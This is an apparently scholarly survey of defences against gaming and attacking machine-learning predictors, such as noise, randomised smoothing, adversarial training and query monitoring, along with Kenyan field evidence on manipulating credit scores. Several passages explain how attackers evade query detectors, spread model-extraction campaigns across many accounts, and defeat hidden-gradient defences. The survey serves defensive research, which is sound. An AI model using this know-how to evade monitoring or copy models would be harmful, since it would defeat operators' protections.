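
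Suppose a lender measures income in thousands of dollars above or below the average, and gives 2 points per thousand. With γ = 0.1 and λ = 10, an observer with unlimited queries concludes that the lender gives 2.2 points per thousand. But the noise makes honest applicants' scores less accurate. Grana proves that it adds a mean squared error of (βγ)²(Var(x) + λ²). If incomes have a standard deviation of $20,000, the added error is 0.04 × (400 + 100) = 20, so a typical score is off by about 4.5 points. Doubling γ would double both the observer's error and the typical error in the scores.

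The loss of accuracy can be much smaller with logistic regression, because the systematic part of the noise is largest for extreme inputs, whose predicted probabilities are often so close to 0 or 1 that the noise hardly changes them. When several features are correlated, the operator can also choose the noise so that the errors partly cancel.

The protection fails if the observer learns either γ or λ. If he knows γ, he can divide his estimated weight of 2.2 by 1 + γ, or 1.1, to recover the original weight of 2. If he knows only λ, he can measure how widely the answers scatter around his fitted line. The scatter has a standard deviation of βγλ, which is 2 points here. He divides this by λ to get 0.2, then subtracts 0.2 from 2.2 to recover the original weight.

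Even with secret settings, the method does little to prevent gaming. The lender now scores applicants with an average weight of 2.2, so the observer has learned the weight that applies to his clients. Grana aims to protect the original parameters and accepts that an attacker can approximate the altered service. The original parameters can be valuable in themselves, for instance if they show how much an advertisement increases sales. Grana's results come from algebra and simulation, without real data.

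### Small random noise against a search

Purely random noise can obstruct an attacker's search for an input that fools the predictor, because the search compares answers to nearly identical inputs. Suppose the attacker darkens one square of a picture and the score for "dog" falls from 0.70 to 0.69. If the service adds new noise to every picture, the noise alone may have caused the drop, so the attacker may keep a change that doesn't help.

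Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, added noise with a standard deviation of 1% of the brightness range to ImageNet photographs. They ran six attacks with up to 20,000 queries per photograph. The attacks' average success rate fell from 87.9% to 10.0%, and HopSkipJump's from 99.6% to 8.4%. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only slightly, from 76.13% to 75.47%.

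Qin, Fan and colleagues argue in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) that such tests overestimate how well small noise protects a model, because an attacker can take larger steps, whose effects are easier to distinguish from the noise. In one test on small images, an attack whose steps were as large as the noise almost never failed. But very large steps make the search less precise, so the attacker can't keep increasing them.

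The attacker can also repeat each query and combine the answers. Byun and colleagues tried this with HopSkipJump on small pictures in ten classes, repeating each query up to 20 times and taking the most common label. They concluded that the repeats used too many queries to be worthwhile, but their results favour repeating when the attacker can make many queries. With 50,000 queries in total, repeating made little difference. With 200,000, the attack succeeded on 46.6% of pictures with repeats and 31.0% without them.

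Qin and colleagues tuned both the step size and the number of repeats for each attack. The table shows how often two attacks, the Square Attack and NES, failed on ImageNet photographs within 10,000 queries when they could change each pixel value by up to 0.05. NES estimates the best direction from the effects of many random changes.

| Defence | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | NES failed | Square Attack failed |
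|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Input noise | 73.0% | 24.5% | 10.1% |
| Adversarial training | 61.6% | 72.4% | 15.9% |
| Adversarial training with stronger input noise | 58.2% | 86.4% | 38.6% |

Noise alone reduced accuracy only slightly, but the Square Attack still succeeded on about nine photographs in ten. Noise also does little against inputs that an attacker has prepared on a substitute model. Byun and colleagues found that it could not effectively stop an attack that combined queries with information from substitutes. It also would not stop the loan applicant who already knows that utilisation affects her score, because lowering her utilisation by 20 points raises the score by 60 points, far more than small noise could hide.

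### Deriving the guarantee of randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses much more noise and combines many answers into one. The service makes many copies of the input, adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy, classifies all the copies and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can change the original input without changing that label. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up. No change shorter than

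R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the result. R is the certified radius. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all values. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. A normally distributed number has a 90% chance of being less than 1.28 standard deviations above its mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

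The simplest case has two labels. Suppose 90% of the noisy copies of a picture are classified as "dog" and the rest as "wolf". When an attacker shifts the picture, the noisy copies shift with it. Cohen and colleagues show that a shift lowers the share of "dog" copies most if the decision boundary is flat and at right angles to the shift. If 90% of the copies fall on the "dog" side of such a boundary, the picture is 1.28 standard deviations of the noise away from it, a distance of 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64. After a shift of 0.3 towards the boundary, about 75% of the copies are still classified as "dog". A shift of 0.64 brings the picture to the boundary, where the vote is tied. With a boundary of any other shape, the attacker would have to shift the picture at least as far to tie the vote.

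The proof assumes nothing about the classifier, so it applies to neural networks of any size. But nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large network, so the operator estimates it from a sample of noisy copies and uses a cautious lower figure. According to *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025), the sample usually contains 10,000 or 100,000 copies, and one elaborate method took up to 52 minutes to certify a single picture.

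The sample also limits the radius. Operators commonly accept a 0.1% chance that the estimate of pA is too high. At that level, even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, the operator can only claim that pA is at least 0.9993, which gives a radius of about 3.2σ. With σ = 0.5, no picture can have a certified radius above 1.6. More noise raises the limit but also makes the pictures harder to recognise.

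### Certified accuracy and its limits

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least that large. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the highest certified accuracies for ImageNet.

| Radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 |
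|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 29% |

The newer method first cleans each noisy copy with a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise. Hedayatnia and colleagues also trained the classifier on pictures that the diffusion model had cleaned badly. Their method beat the best earlier diffusion method they tested by 6 percentage points at a radius of 0.5 and 5 points at 1.0. This lead may be partly luck, because they tested only 100 ImageNet photographs and chance alone could shift their figures by nearly 10 points.

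Light noise gives higher certified accuracy at small radii, but large radii require heavy noise, so no single noise level suits every picture. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) choose the level separately for each picture. An attacker might try to change the chosen level, so the method also smooths that choice and certifies only the smaller of the two radii. This takes about 60% more computing. On ImageNet, they report improvements of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% over earlier methods at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5.

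Even the largest certified changes are small compared with those allowed in attack experiments. Cohen and colleagues note that a change of length 1 could alter 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255. The Square Attack experiments allowed a change of 0.05 to each of 150,528 values, for a total length of up to 0.05 × √150,528, or about 19. A certificate with a radius of 3 doesn't rule out such an attack. It also doesn't guarantee that the label is right, only that changes within the radius won't alter it.

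*LipNeXt* (2026) argues that smoothing is unsuitable for security-critical uses because a certificate has a small chance of being wrong, and promotes a rival method whose guarantees don't depend on chance. A 0.1% risk seems minor compared with the 36% of photographs for which Hedayatnia and colleagues had no correct certified label at a radius of 1.

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to another kind of data, records of network traffic, and tests it with attacks prepared on a substitute model. In every test, the share of records that withstood these attacks exceeded the certified share, by up to 30 percentage points. The paper attributes the large gap to cautious certificates, but transferred attacks often miss changes that would have worked, so weak attacks could explain part of it.

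Smoothing doesn't make a model harder to study. Qin and colleagues point out that a majority vote over many copies may even help an attacker by providing steadier answers for estimating the best direction.

Smoothing has no effect on the decisions of a linear rule such as the loan score. Cohen and colleagues prove that a smoothed linear classifier is identical to the original, because the noise is equally likely to raise or lower the score. The rule would refuse most noisy copies of an applicant who scores 410 and approve most copies of one who scores 430. The applicant with the helpful brother would still need to lower her utilisation to 40%, and her certified radius is the distance she already had to cover to reach the boundary.

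### Training on manipulated inputs

Adversarial training tries to move the decision boundary away from inputs that an attacker could easily reach. For each training picture, the developer runs an attack on the current model to find a small change that greatly increases its error. The developer then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error on the changed picture, and repeats this throughout training. Formally, the aim is to choose weights w that minimise the average over the training data of

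max L(w, x + δ, y) over all changes δ no larger than ε,

where x is the picture, y its correct label and L the model's error.

In a linear classifier, the attacker's best change moves the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, so the attacker can flip a correct label unless the score is further than that from the threshold. Training on pictures altered this way therefore favours weights with a smaller total absolute value, even if they fit the unaltered pictures less well.

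In tests by Byun and colleagues, the HopSkipJump attack succeeded on 36.0% of ImageNet photographs against an adversarially trained classifier, compared with 99.6% against an ordinary one. The 36.0% seems to include photographs that the classifier mislabelled before the attack. The adversarially trained classifier was also less accurate on unaltered photographs, at 57.9% compared with 76.13% for the ordinary one, so about 18 more of every 100 honest users would get a wrong answer.

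Unlike smoothing, adversarial training gives no guarantee. According to Cohen and colleagues, an operator can usually say only that a particular attack failed. Hedayatnia and colleagues add that training against one kind of change often doesn't protect against others. Adversarial training may also make label-only membership inference easier, because it pushes the boundary away from training records.

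A lender can't use the methods developed for photographs without adapting them, because an applicant may make a large change to one figure and none to the rest. Strategy-robust rules apply the idea behind those methods to the changes that applicants would choose.

### Defences that hid the gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner warned in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defence can appear to work because it disables the usual attack, even though inputs that fool the model still exist. Suppose a service rounds each pixel to one of a few brightness levels before classifying a picture. A tiny change usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero and an attack that follows it fails. But a somewhat larger change can still fool the classifier, and the attacker can find one by calculating the gradient as if the rounding weren't there. If the defence uses randomness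 instead, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on hidden gradients. They got around six of these completely and the seventh in part. Later evaluations, up to 2026, have repeatedly shown that defences protect much less when the attacker adapts to them.

Adding small noise to inputs has a similar weakness. It makes inputs that fool the classifier harder to find, but most of them still fool it. Byun and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot stop an attacker who has the model's parameters. Its value therefore depends on how hard it is to get the parameters or train a good substitute.

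### Scores that harmless content cannot lower

A monotonic classifier's score can move in only one direction as a feature increases, for some or all of its features. If a malware detector is monotonic in the content of a file, adding content can never lower the file's maliciousness score. This blocks one of the easiest ways to disguise a malicious program, which is to add harmless data that the program never uses.

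Suppose a phishing filter adds 3 points for "urgent" and 2 for "password", subtracts 1 each for "agenda" and "minutes", and blocks any email with 4 or more points. A fraudulent email containing the first two words scores 5. The sender adds the other two words in small print, which lowers the score to 3, so the email gets through. A monotonic filter can't subtract points for words, so the email still scores 5 however much harmless text the sender adds.

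The monotonic filter blocks some honest email because it can no longer use evidence that was useful while nobody was faking it. For example, an IT department might send a real email about an urgent password change, together with the agenda and minutes of a meeting. The original filter would let it through with 3 points, but the monotonic filter blocks it. The operator could raise the threshold to 6, but then the fraudulent email would get through as well.

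The guarantee depends on how the operator defines the features. If the filter measures the proportion of suspicious words instead of their number, harmless text lowers that proportion, and the sender can dilute the message as before. The guarantee also covers only additions. A sender can replace "password" with "passcode", which removes a suspicious feature and may not add another.

Monotonic rules work best where adding content is easy but removing the suspicious part is hard, as with a malicious program that needs certain instructions to run. They don't help with credit utilisation, because the loan score already falls steadily as utilisation rises, and the applicant games it by lowering utilisation.

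### Dropping features that are cheap to change

The surest way to stop people gaming a feature is not to use it. If the lender ignored utilisation, the applicant would gain nothing by borrowing $2,000 from her brother. Secrecy would no longer matter for that feature, and an observer with unlimited queries could learn only that it has no effect.

The lender would also lose what it learns from utilisation about people who don't game it. If it replaced each applicant's utilisation with an average of 30%, it would subtract 90 points from everyone. Consider someone who earns $30,000, has lived at her address for a year and owes nothing on her cards. Her score would fall from 400 + 60 + 10 = 470 to 380, and the lender would refuse her because it had ignored her low utilisation, which was the best evidence that she handles credit carefully.

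Whether dropping the feature is worthwhile depends on how many people game it. Suppose a rule that uses utilisation classifies 80% of applicants correctly if nobody games it and 70% if everybody does, while a rule without utilisation classifies 76% correctly. If accuracy falls in proportion to the share of applicants who game the feature, dropping it improves accuracy only when that share exceeds 40%. Below that level, the lender might do better to keep the feature but give it less weight, as in the models of underweighted data.

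Removing one feature can also lead applicants to game another. If the number of recent credit applications is correlated with utilisation, a model retrained without utilisation will probably give that number more weight, so applicants will have more reason to time their applications carefully. A lender that drops a feature because it is easy to game therefore has to check which features the retrained model relies on instead.

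### Limiting the influence of a training record

Differential privacy also limits influence, but it concerns the records used for training. Suppose two sets of training data, S and S′, differ in one person's record. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set of possible results E,

Pr[M(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(S′) ∈ E] + δ.

Here ε is a privacy setting, unrelated to the limit on changes to an input. If ε = 0.1 and δ is negligible, a result that had a 10% chance without a borrower's record has at most about an 11% chance with it.

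Differential privacy limits membership inference. With ε = 1, a test that wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members can find at most about 0.27% of members, because the second rate can be at most e (about 2.72) times the first. Against an unprotected image classifier, the likelihood-ratio test found 8.4% of members at the same false-positive rate.

But differential privacy doesn't limit how much the output changes when an applicant changes her own figures. A lender could train its loan formula privately and still end up with the same weights as it would without privacy, so lowering her credit utilisation would help her just as much. The lender could also publish the privately trained formula without weakening the protection of past borrowers, which would make the formula very easy to game.

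The two kinds of influence are easy to confuse because similar mathematics applies to both. Cohen and colleagues note that an earlier version of randomised smoothing was called PixelDP, after differential privacy. PixelDP used inequalities from the privacy literature to limit the effect of changes to the input being classified, whereas ordinary differential privacy limits the effect of a training record.

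### Private prediction against adaptive queries

Training a private model can take many more records than ordinary training. *Private Prediction via Shrinkage* (Yan, 2026) gives the example of a rule with a single cutoff. Ordinary methods can learn it from a few examples, but no differentially private method can learn it if the input can take infinitely many values. Private prediction avoids this problem by never releasing the model. The service answers queries one at a time, and the privacy guarantee covers all its answers together.

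The service splits the training records into many blocks and trains a separate rule on each. It answers a query by taking a vote among the rules and adding noise to the count. Each person's record is in only one block, so it affects at most one vote. If the vote is lopsided, the answer reveals almost nothing about any one record, so most of the privacy loss comes from close votes.

Yan's method gives a random answer when the vote among its rules is close, then keeps only the rules that agree with that answer. Each close vote therefore eliminates some rules, until the remaining ones agree on every later query. For linear rules, the number of close votes depends on the number of features, not on the number of queries.

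This works even if an attacker chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers. The number of training records needed grows roughly as d^5.5 × log T, where d is the number of features and T the number of queries. With the earlier general method, it grows as √T. Going from a thousand queries to a million multiplies √T by about 32 but only doubles log T.

The improvement is mostly theoretical for now because of the factor of d^5.5, which is over 300,000 with ten features. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, the new method needs fewer records than the old one only after roughly a trillion queries. Yan proves logarithmic growth against adaptive queries only for linear rules. For other rules, Yan's method requires the attacker to fix all his queries in advance, and Yan leaves open whether a similar result is possible when the attacker adapts.

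The accuracy guarantee covers the population that the training records came from. It doesn't extend to every query an attacker invents, and the method deliberately randomizes its answers when votes are close. The method also doesn't keep the queries private.

A broker could still use such a service to find the lender's decision boundary by bisection. The guarantee would only prevent him from learning much about whether a particular past borrower's record was used to train the rules.

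## Experiments on monitoring queries and raising their cost

In query monitoring, an operator keeps a record of past queries and looks for patterns that suggest an attack. It can then refuse to answer, close the account or charge more. For example, a broker who looks for a lender's decision boundary by bisection sends a series of applications that differ only in card utilisation. Each application looks ordinary on its own, so the lender has to compare them to see the pattern. Unlike noise or rounding, monitoring leaves honest users' answers unchanged, unless the operator mistakes an honest user for an attacker.

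Evasion and copying produce different query patterns. Someone who wants a classifier to mislabel a photograph sends many slight variations of it. Someone who wants to copy the model needs to know how it behaves on all kinds of inputs, so his queries may not resemble one another. But he often has too few real examples and adds artificial or unrelated ones, so his queries as a whole differ from ordinary use.

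### Matching similar queries

In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) built a detector for attacks that send many similar queries from one account. A neural network reduces each picture to 256 numbers, which are similar for pictures that look alike. For each new query, the detector finds the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account and averages their distances from the new one. If the average is below a threshold, the operator closes the account.

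The researchers tested this on small pictures in ten classes. The Boundary Attack took about 14,700 queries to produce one mislabelled picture and set off 288 alarms, or one every 51 queries. This is close to the maximum rate, because the detector clears its memory after each alarm and must store 50 queries before it can raise another. When the researchers disguised the pictures before submitting them, their best attack still set off 97 alarms, so an attacker would have needed about 97 accounts.

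Chen and colleagues set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures. At that rate, an honest customer who sends 1,000 pictures will set off one false alarm on average, and may lose her account. They accept that a real service may need a lower rate. Storage is less of a problem, because a user who sent 1,800 queries a minute for 100 hours would generate 5.5 GB of records, which would have cost $0.14 a month to store in 2019.

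*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compares each query with those from all accounts, which requires a faster method. It rounds the pixel values coarsely and divides the picture into overlapping strips of 20 or 50 values. A hash function with a secret extra input turns each strip into an unpredictable number, and the 50 highest numbers form the picture's fingerprint. Blacklight flags a query if more than 25 of its 50 numbers match a stored fingerprint. A small colour picture with 3,072 values has 3,053 strips of 20. Changing one value affects at most 20 strips, so on average it changes less than one of the 50 numbers.

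Li and colleagues ran five attacks on four image classifiers, and Blacklight detected every attack. It needed two to seven queries on average to detect four of the attacks, and 19 to 48 for the Boundary Attack. When the service refused the flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Blacklight wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary pictures, and its fingerprints for a million queries took up about 2 GB.

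The ordinary pictures in these tests were mostly unrelated, which makes false alarms unlikely. But honest users of a loan calculator often send near-duplicates. For example, an applicant deciding how much debt to pay off may enter 60% credit utilisation, then 50%, then 40%. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) argues more generally that innocent queries can be unexpectedly similar, so comparing them one by one causes false alarms.

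Short attacks also give similarity detectors fewer queries to compare. Chen and colleagues' detector can't raise an alarm until it has stored 50 queries, but the recent attack by Liu and colleagues changed the labels of more than half of its photographs within 50 queries. Li and colleagues removed queries from their recorded attacks to simulate faster ones. When only ten queries remained in each attack, Blacklight detected between 31% and 100% of them, depending on the attack.

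### Testing the distribution of queries

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector for clients who try to copy the predictor. For each query, the detector measures the distance to the nearest earlier query from the same client that received the same label. For ordinary clients, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. A client who tries to copy the predictor by shifting old inputs a fixed amount produces a spike at that distance. Once a client has sent more than 100 queries, the detector uses a standard measure of how well the distances fit a bell curve and raises an alarm if the fit is too poor.

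In tests on handwritten digits, PRADA raised no false alarms, and it took 120 of 1,600 queries to detect the copying method that Papernot and colleagues had used on MetaMind. The first 100 queries were real digits, so PRADA needed only about 20 artificial ones. It detected another attack, which began with random inputs, only after more than 5,000 of 10,000 queries.

Attacks were harder to detect with traffic signs. A threshold that caused no false alarms missed one attack. A stricter threshold caught that attack after 440 queries, but caused many false alarms when the researchers simulated a car photographing the same sign as it approached. The detector stored 1 to 30 MB for each honest client who sent 6,000 queries.

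PRADA checks for artificial spacing between inputs, so it has little to detect when a copier submits real photographs. *D-ADD* (2025) describes it as unsuitable against copying with unrelated photographs and against newer copying methods. A broker who learns only from his clients' real applications would be even harder to distinguish from an honest one.

### Attackers who know about the detector

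An attacker can also hide his queries among others. Juuti and colleagues estimate that he would need three to ten extra queries for every useful one to make the distances between queries follow a bell curve again. This is a lower bound, because they calculated the distances needed without creating inputs that produce them, and several simple ways of creating such inputs failed.

Similarity detectors such as Blacklight did worse. Li and colleagues had tried several adaptive attacks on Blacklight with little success, but Feng and colleagues developed a stronger one for *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023). This attack restored much of the attackers' success, and *AdvQDet* (2024) reports that it bypassed the earlier detectors. An operator can respond by flagging queries that are less alike, but will then flag more honest users. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off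 for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) argues that this trade-off is inherent in similarity detection.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) proposes a second check to improve the trade-off between detection and false alarms. Frames from a security camera look alike, but the small changes in the model's probabilities from one frame to the next should be unrelated. In an attack, each query depends on the previous answers, so the probabilities show a pattern over time. Lee and colleagues report detecting up to 100% of attacks with at most 6% false alarms, compared with 97% and 42% for earlier detectors.

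They also report that their detector withstands the 2023 attack. But that attack predates the second check, so a test against someone who tries to defeat both would be more convincing. Even a 6% false-alarm rate is high when attacks are rare. If 1% of what the detector examines belongs to an attack, it will raise about six false alarms for each real one.

### A budget of 10,000 queries

An operator can limit query rates without recognising an attack. Suppose an attack needs 10,000 queries and the lender allows each account 100 a day. The attack takes 100 days with one account but only one day with 100 accounts, because the attacker can combine the answers from all of them.

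The protection therefore depends on how hard it is to get another account. If the lender requires a phone number or payment card and each verified account costs the attacker $5, the one-day attack costs $500. Halving the limit to 50 queries a day would add another $500, but it would also interrupt an honest broker who files 60 applications a day.

Charging for queries raises an attacker's costs regardless of how many accounts they use. Chen and colleagues calculated that their best attack would cost about $20 at Google's 2019 price of $1.50 per 1,000 queries. If the detector remembered each account's last 10,000 queries, an attacker could avoid detection by sending enough unrelated queries between the attack queries, but this would raise the cost to about $1,500. That would deter someone who wanted one photograph mislabelled, but perhaps not someone who wanted a $20,000 loan.

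### Copying through many accounts

Using many accounts also defeats detectors that examine each account separately, such as PRADA and the detector from Chen and colleagues. Blacklight still finds near-duplicate queries because it compares queries across accounts. But copying a model doesn't require near-duplicate queries, and AI companies have reported copying campaigns that used large networks of accounts.

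Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested whether an operator could recognise a distributed extraction campaign when only the content of the queries linked the accounts. He inserted 50 simulated colluding accounts into real chatbot traffic. Together they sent about 1,640 queries a week, and no account sent more than an ordinary user might. Detectors that analysed one account at a time caught almost nothing. A monitor that flagged groups of accounts with unusually concentrated topics caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with about 2% false alarms.

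When the colluders mixed in ordinary questions, a monitor that looked for accounts departing from normal topics in the same direction still caught them in 50% to 96% of weeks. Some campaigns evaded every detector, but hiding made the stolen answers less useful. A small student model trained on them gained at most 42% as much as one trained on the answers to an easily detected campaign.

These tests favoured the operator because colluders made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each. When colluders made up 2.5% or less, as they probably would on a large service, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable. The monitor also doesn't distinguish theft from other coordinated work. Groups of accounts that were only testing a model on a set of maths problems triggered it in about 80% of weeks.

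Khilar proves that some campaigns must escape detection. If, in a share π of weeks, some group of honest users behaves exactly as the colluders would, no detector with a false-alarm rate of at most α can catch the campaign in more than α/π of weeks. For example, if such a group appears in 5% of weeks and the operator tolerates a 1% false-alarm rate, the limit is 20% of weeks.

An operator can also test all its traffic together. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) describes a test for whether the meaning of the queries in a period has shifted from normal use, even if they come from many users. Ordinary users also change their topics, and in Khilar's experiments a test of this type raised false alarms in 11.6% of weeks, although he had set the false-alarm rate to 1%.

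### Searches that never reach the operator

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their detector cannot catch an attacker who searches on a substitute model. They suggest combining it with adversarial training on pictures manipulated using several other models. In their test, this reduced the success rate of one transfer attack from 73.8% to 14.4%, but it nearly doubled the classifier's error rate on unaltered pictures, from 7.8% to 14.6%.

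Monitoring might still catch an attacker who trains his substitute model by querying the predictor. But if he trains it on independent data, he sends no queries until he submits the finished input.

### Making suspicious users compute more

In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) require computing time from users instead of money. Before a user can read an answer, her computer has to find text that, added to a string from the server, produces a hash beginning with a set number of binary zeros. This can only be done by trial and error and takes 2^k attempts on average for k zeros, so 20 zeros take about a million attempts and each further zero doubles the work. The server can check the result with a single calculation.

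The difficulty of the work required for each query depends on how much the user seems to be learning. As in private prediction, the operator has many models vote on each query. A close vote reveals more, so it adds more to the running total of information revealed to that user. The work grows exponentially with the gap between this total and what an honest user would have reached after the same number of queries.

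The table shows the results for a classifier of handwritten digits.

| User | Queries | Seconds without puzzles | Seconds with puzzles | Accuracy of the resulting copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest user | 10,000 | 73.6 | 83.9 | 98.4% |
| Copier with unrelated photographs | 10,000 | 73.6 | 21,283 | 98.7% |
| Copier who alters a few real digits | 10,000 | 73.6 | 91.1 | 81.4% |
| Copier with many real digits | 8,000 | 58.9 | 67.1 | 99.5% |
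| Copier with artificial images only | 2,000,000 | 14,375 | 276,904 | 95.2% |

The puzzles slowed the copier who used unrelated photographs by a factor of almost 290, but he still had an excellent copy in under six hours. They slowed the copier who had many real digits no more than the honest user, and he made the best copy. A broker with a file of real applications is in much the same position as this second copier.

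The third row matters most for gaming because it covers the method Papernot and colleagues used. A substitute of about this accuracy was enough to fool MetaMind's classifier, yet the puzzles added less than 18 seconds to this kind of copying. They slowed the copying of a house-number classifier more, from 833 to 6,424 seconds.

The honest users in these tests sent pictures like those the classifier was trained on. A customer with unusual pictures would probably face harder puzzles, and anyone with a slow computer would wait longer. An attacker could also open new accounts to keep each running total low. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest preventing this by setting the difficulty for each query separately, but they did not test the idea.

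### When a delay is long enough

A delay helps if the attacker's information goes out of date before he can use it. Suppose the lender replaces its model every 30 days. With a limit of 100 queries a day, each account can send 3,000 queries to one version, so an attack that needs 10,000 requires four accounts. The 119,000 queries that Lowd and Meek's spammer typically needed would require 40. If the lender checks identities carefully, an attacker can probably still get four accounts, though 40 may be hard. If borrowers' behavior changes little from month to month, the new model will resemble the old one and much of what the attacker learned will still be true.

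Khilar shows that if weekly results are independent, the best detector takes on average about ln(1/α)/D weeks to recognise an ongoing attack, where α is the allowed false-alarm rate and D measures how much weekly results during the attack differ statistically from normal ones. With α = 1% and D = 0.5, detection takes about nine weeks. If the attacker hides well enough to halve D, it takes about 18 weeks, so an attacker who needs only four will usually finish before the alarm.

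Monitoring is therefore most useful against attacks that need many similar queries, on services where new accounts are expensive and good substitute models are hard to train. It doesn't help against an applicant who already knows what to change and sends the lender only one application.

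## Field evidence from scoring borrowers and welfare applicants

When a lender publishes its scoring rule, every applicant can see what to change, and limiting queries can't prevent that. The harm depends on how many people respond and how far they can change each feature. Simulations rely on assumptions about both, but researchers measured them in a field experiment in Kenya. Welfare records from Colombia and Georgia also show what officials and families did when real benefits depended on a score.

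### Paying people to use their phones like high earners

Many Kenyans borrow small sums through apps that score them on how they use their phones. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight built a similar app for the experiment they describe in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025). They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners through a research centre in Nairobi. The app recorded when people called, texted, charged their phones or opened other apps, and turned these records into more than 1,000 features.

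Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money. Instead, the app paid a weekly reward that depended on its prediction of the person's income, intelligence or some other characteristic. The researchers already had a measure of each characteristic, mostly from a survey that participants filled in when they joined, so they could calculate how far each payment was from the correct amount.

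Before testing any guesses, the researchers had to find out how hard each behaviour was to change. In some weeks, participants received a fixed payment and had no reason to use their phones differently. In other weeks, the app paid them for one behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call, up to 250 shillings. The researchers drew the behaviour and the amount at random. According to the 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, some amounts were negative, so people lost money for each call or text. Because the offers were random, differences in behaviour between people with high and low offers show the effect of the money.

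Paying people one cent more per text led them to send about 25 more texts a week, while paying one cent more for each person they called during working hours raised the number of people they called by only 0.5. The estimate for texts is imprecise, with a standard error of 16, but the responses taken together were far too strong to be due to chance. People found it easier to change their outgoing calls and texts than their incoming ones, and easier to change a simple total than a more complicated measure such as how much their texting varied from day to day.

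Paying people for one behaviour sometimes changed another. When the app paid for missed incoming calls, people also sent more texts, perhaps to ask friends to ring them. Most such effects were estimated too imprecisely to use, so the researchers left them out when designing their rules.

### Turning responses into costs

The researchers assumed that each further change is harder than the last. Let x be the number of texts a person would send anyway and z the number she sends once the rule applies. In their model, the change costs her

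½c(z − x)²,

where c measures how hard the behaviour is to change. Once she has added ten texts, the next one costs her about 10c. If each text earns her β, she keeps adding texts until the next one would cost more than β. She therefore stops at

z = x + β/c.

Björkegren and colleagues estimated c at about 0.035 for a text sent, 0.48 for a call made and 1.11 for a call received, with money in cents. Paying a participant without advanced technical skills one cent per text or call therefore adds about 1/0.035 = 29 texts, two outgoing calls or one incoming call. For a person's average call duration, c was over 3 million per squared second, so no reward in the experiment could have changed it noticeably.

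The formula implies that doubling the reward doubles the response. Behaviour in the experiment was roughly consistent with this, although people responded less to penalties than to rewards. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th. Participants who described their technical skills as advanced found it only 9% easier than the others, so a lender could not have predicted most of the variation in gaming ability by asking about skills.

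### Fitting a rule to the behaviour it causes

Suppose a lender uses one feature and gives each person α + βz. It wants this to be as close as possible to y, the right amount for that person. An ordinary regression chooses α and β to minimise the average of (y − α − βx)² among people who had no reason to change x. But once the rule applies, they change x to x + β/c. If m = 1/c is the ease with which a person games the feature, the strategy-robust rule minimises the average of

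(y − α − βx − β²m)².

The last term contains β² because a larger weight leads people to change the feature more and also makes each change count for more.

If everyone finds gaming equally easy, it raises every score by the same amount, β²m. The lender can lower α by that amount, keep β the same, and predict exactly as well as before. People still waste effort on gaming, but it doesn't distort the lender's comparison of who deserves more.

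Gaming harms prediction when people differ in how easy they find it. Suppose that m varies but is unrelated to x and y. With the best choice of α, the mean squared error is

Var(y) − 2β Cov(x, y) + β² Var(x) + β⁴ Var(m).

Var is the variance, which measures how widely a quantity varies between people, and Cov(x, y) measures how strongly the feature and the right amount vary together. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

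β Var(x) + 2β³ Var(m) = Cov(x, y).

An ordinary regression leaves out the second term.

Suppose Var(y) = 10, Var(x) = 1, Var(m) = 1 and Cov(x, y) = 3. Ordinary regression gives β = 3 and an error of 10 − 18 + 9 = 1 if nobody games the rule. When people do, the last term adds 3⁴ = 81, so the error is 82, even if the lender corrects α for the average change. The strategy-robust rule uses β = 1, which solves β + 2β³ = 3. Its error is 5 without gaming and 6 with it.

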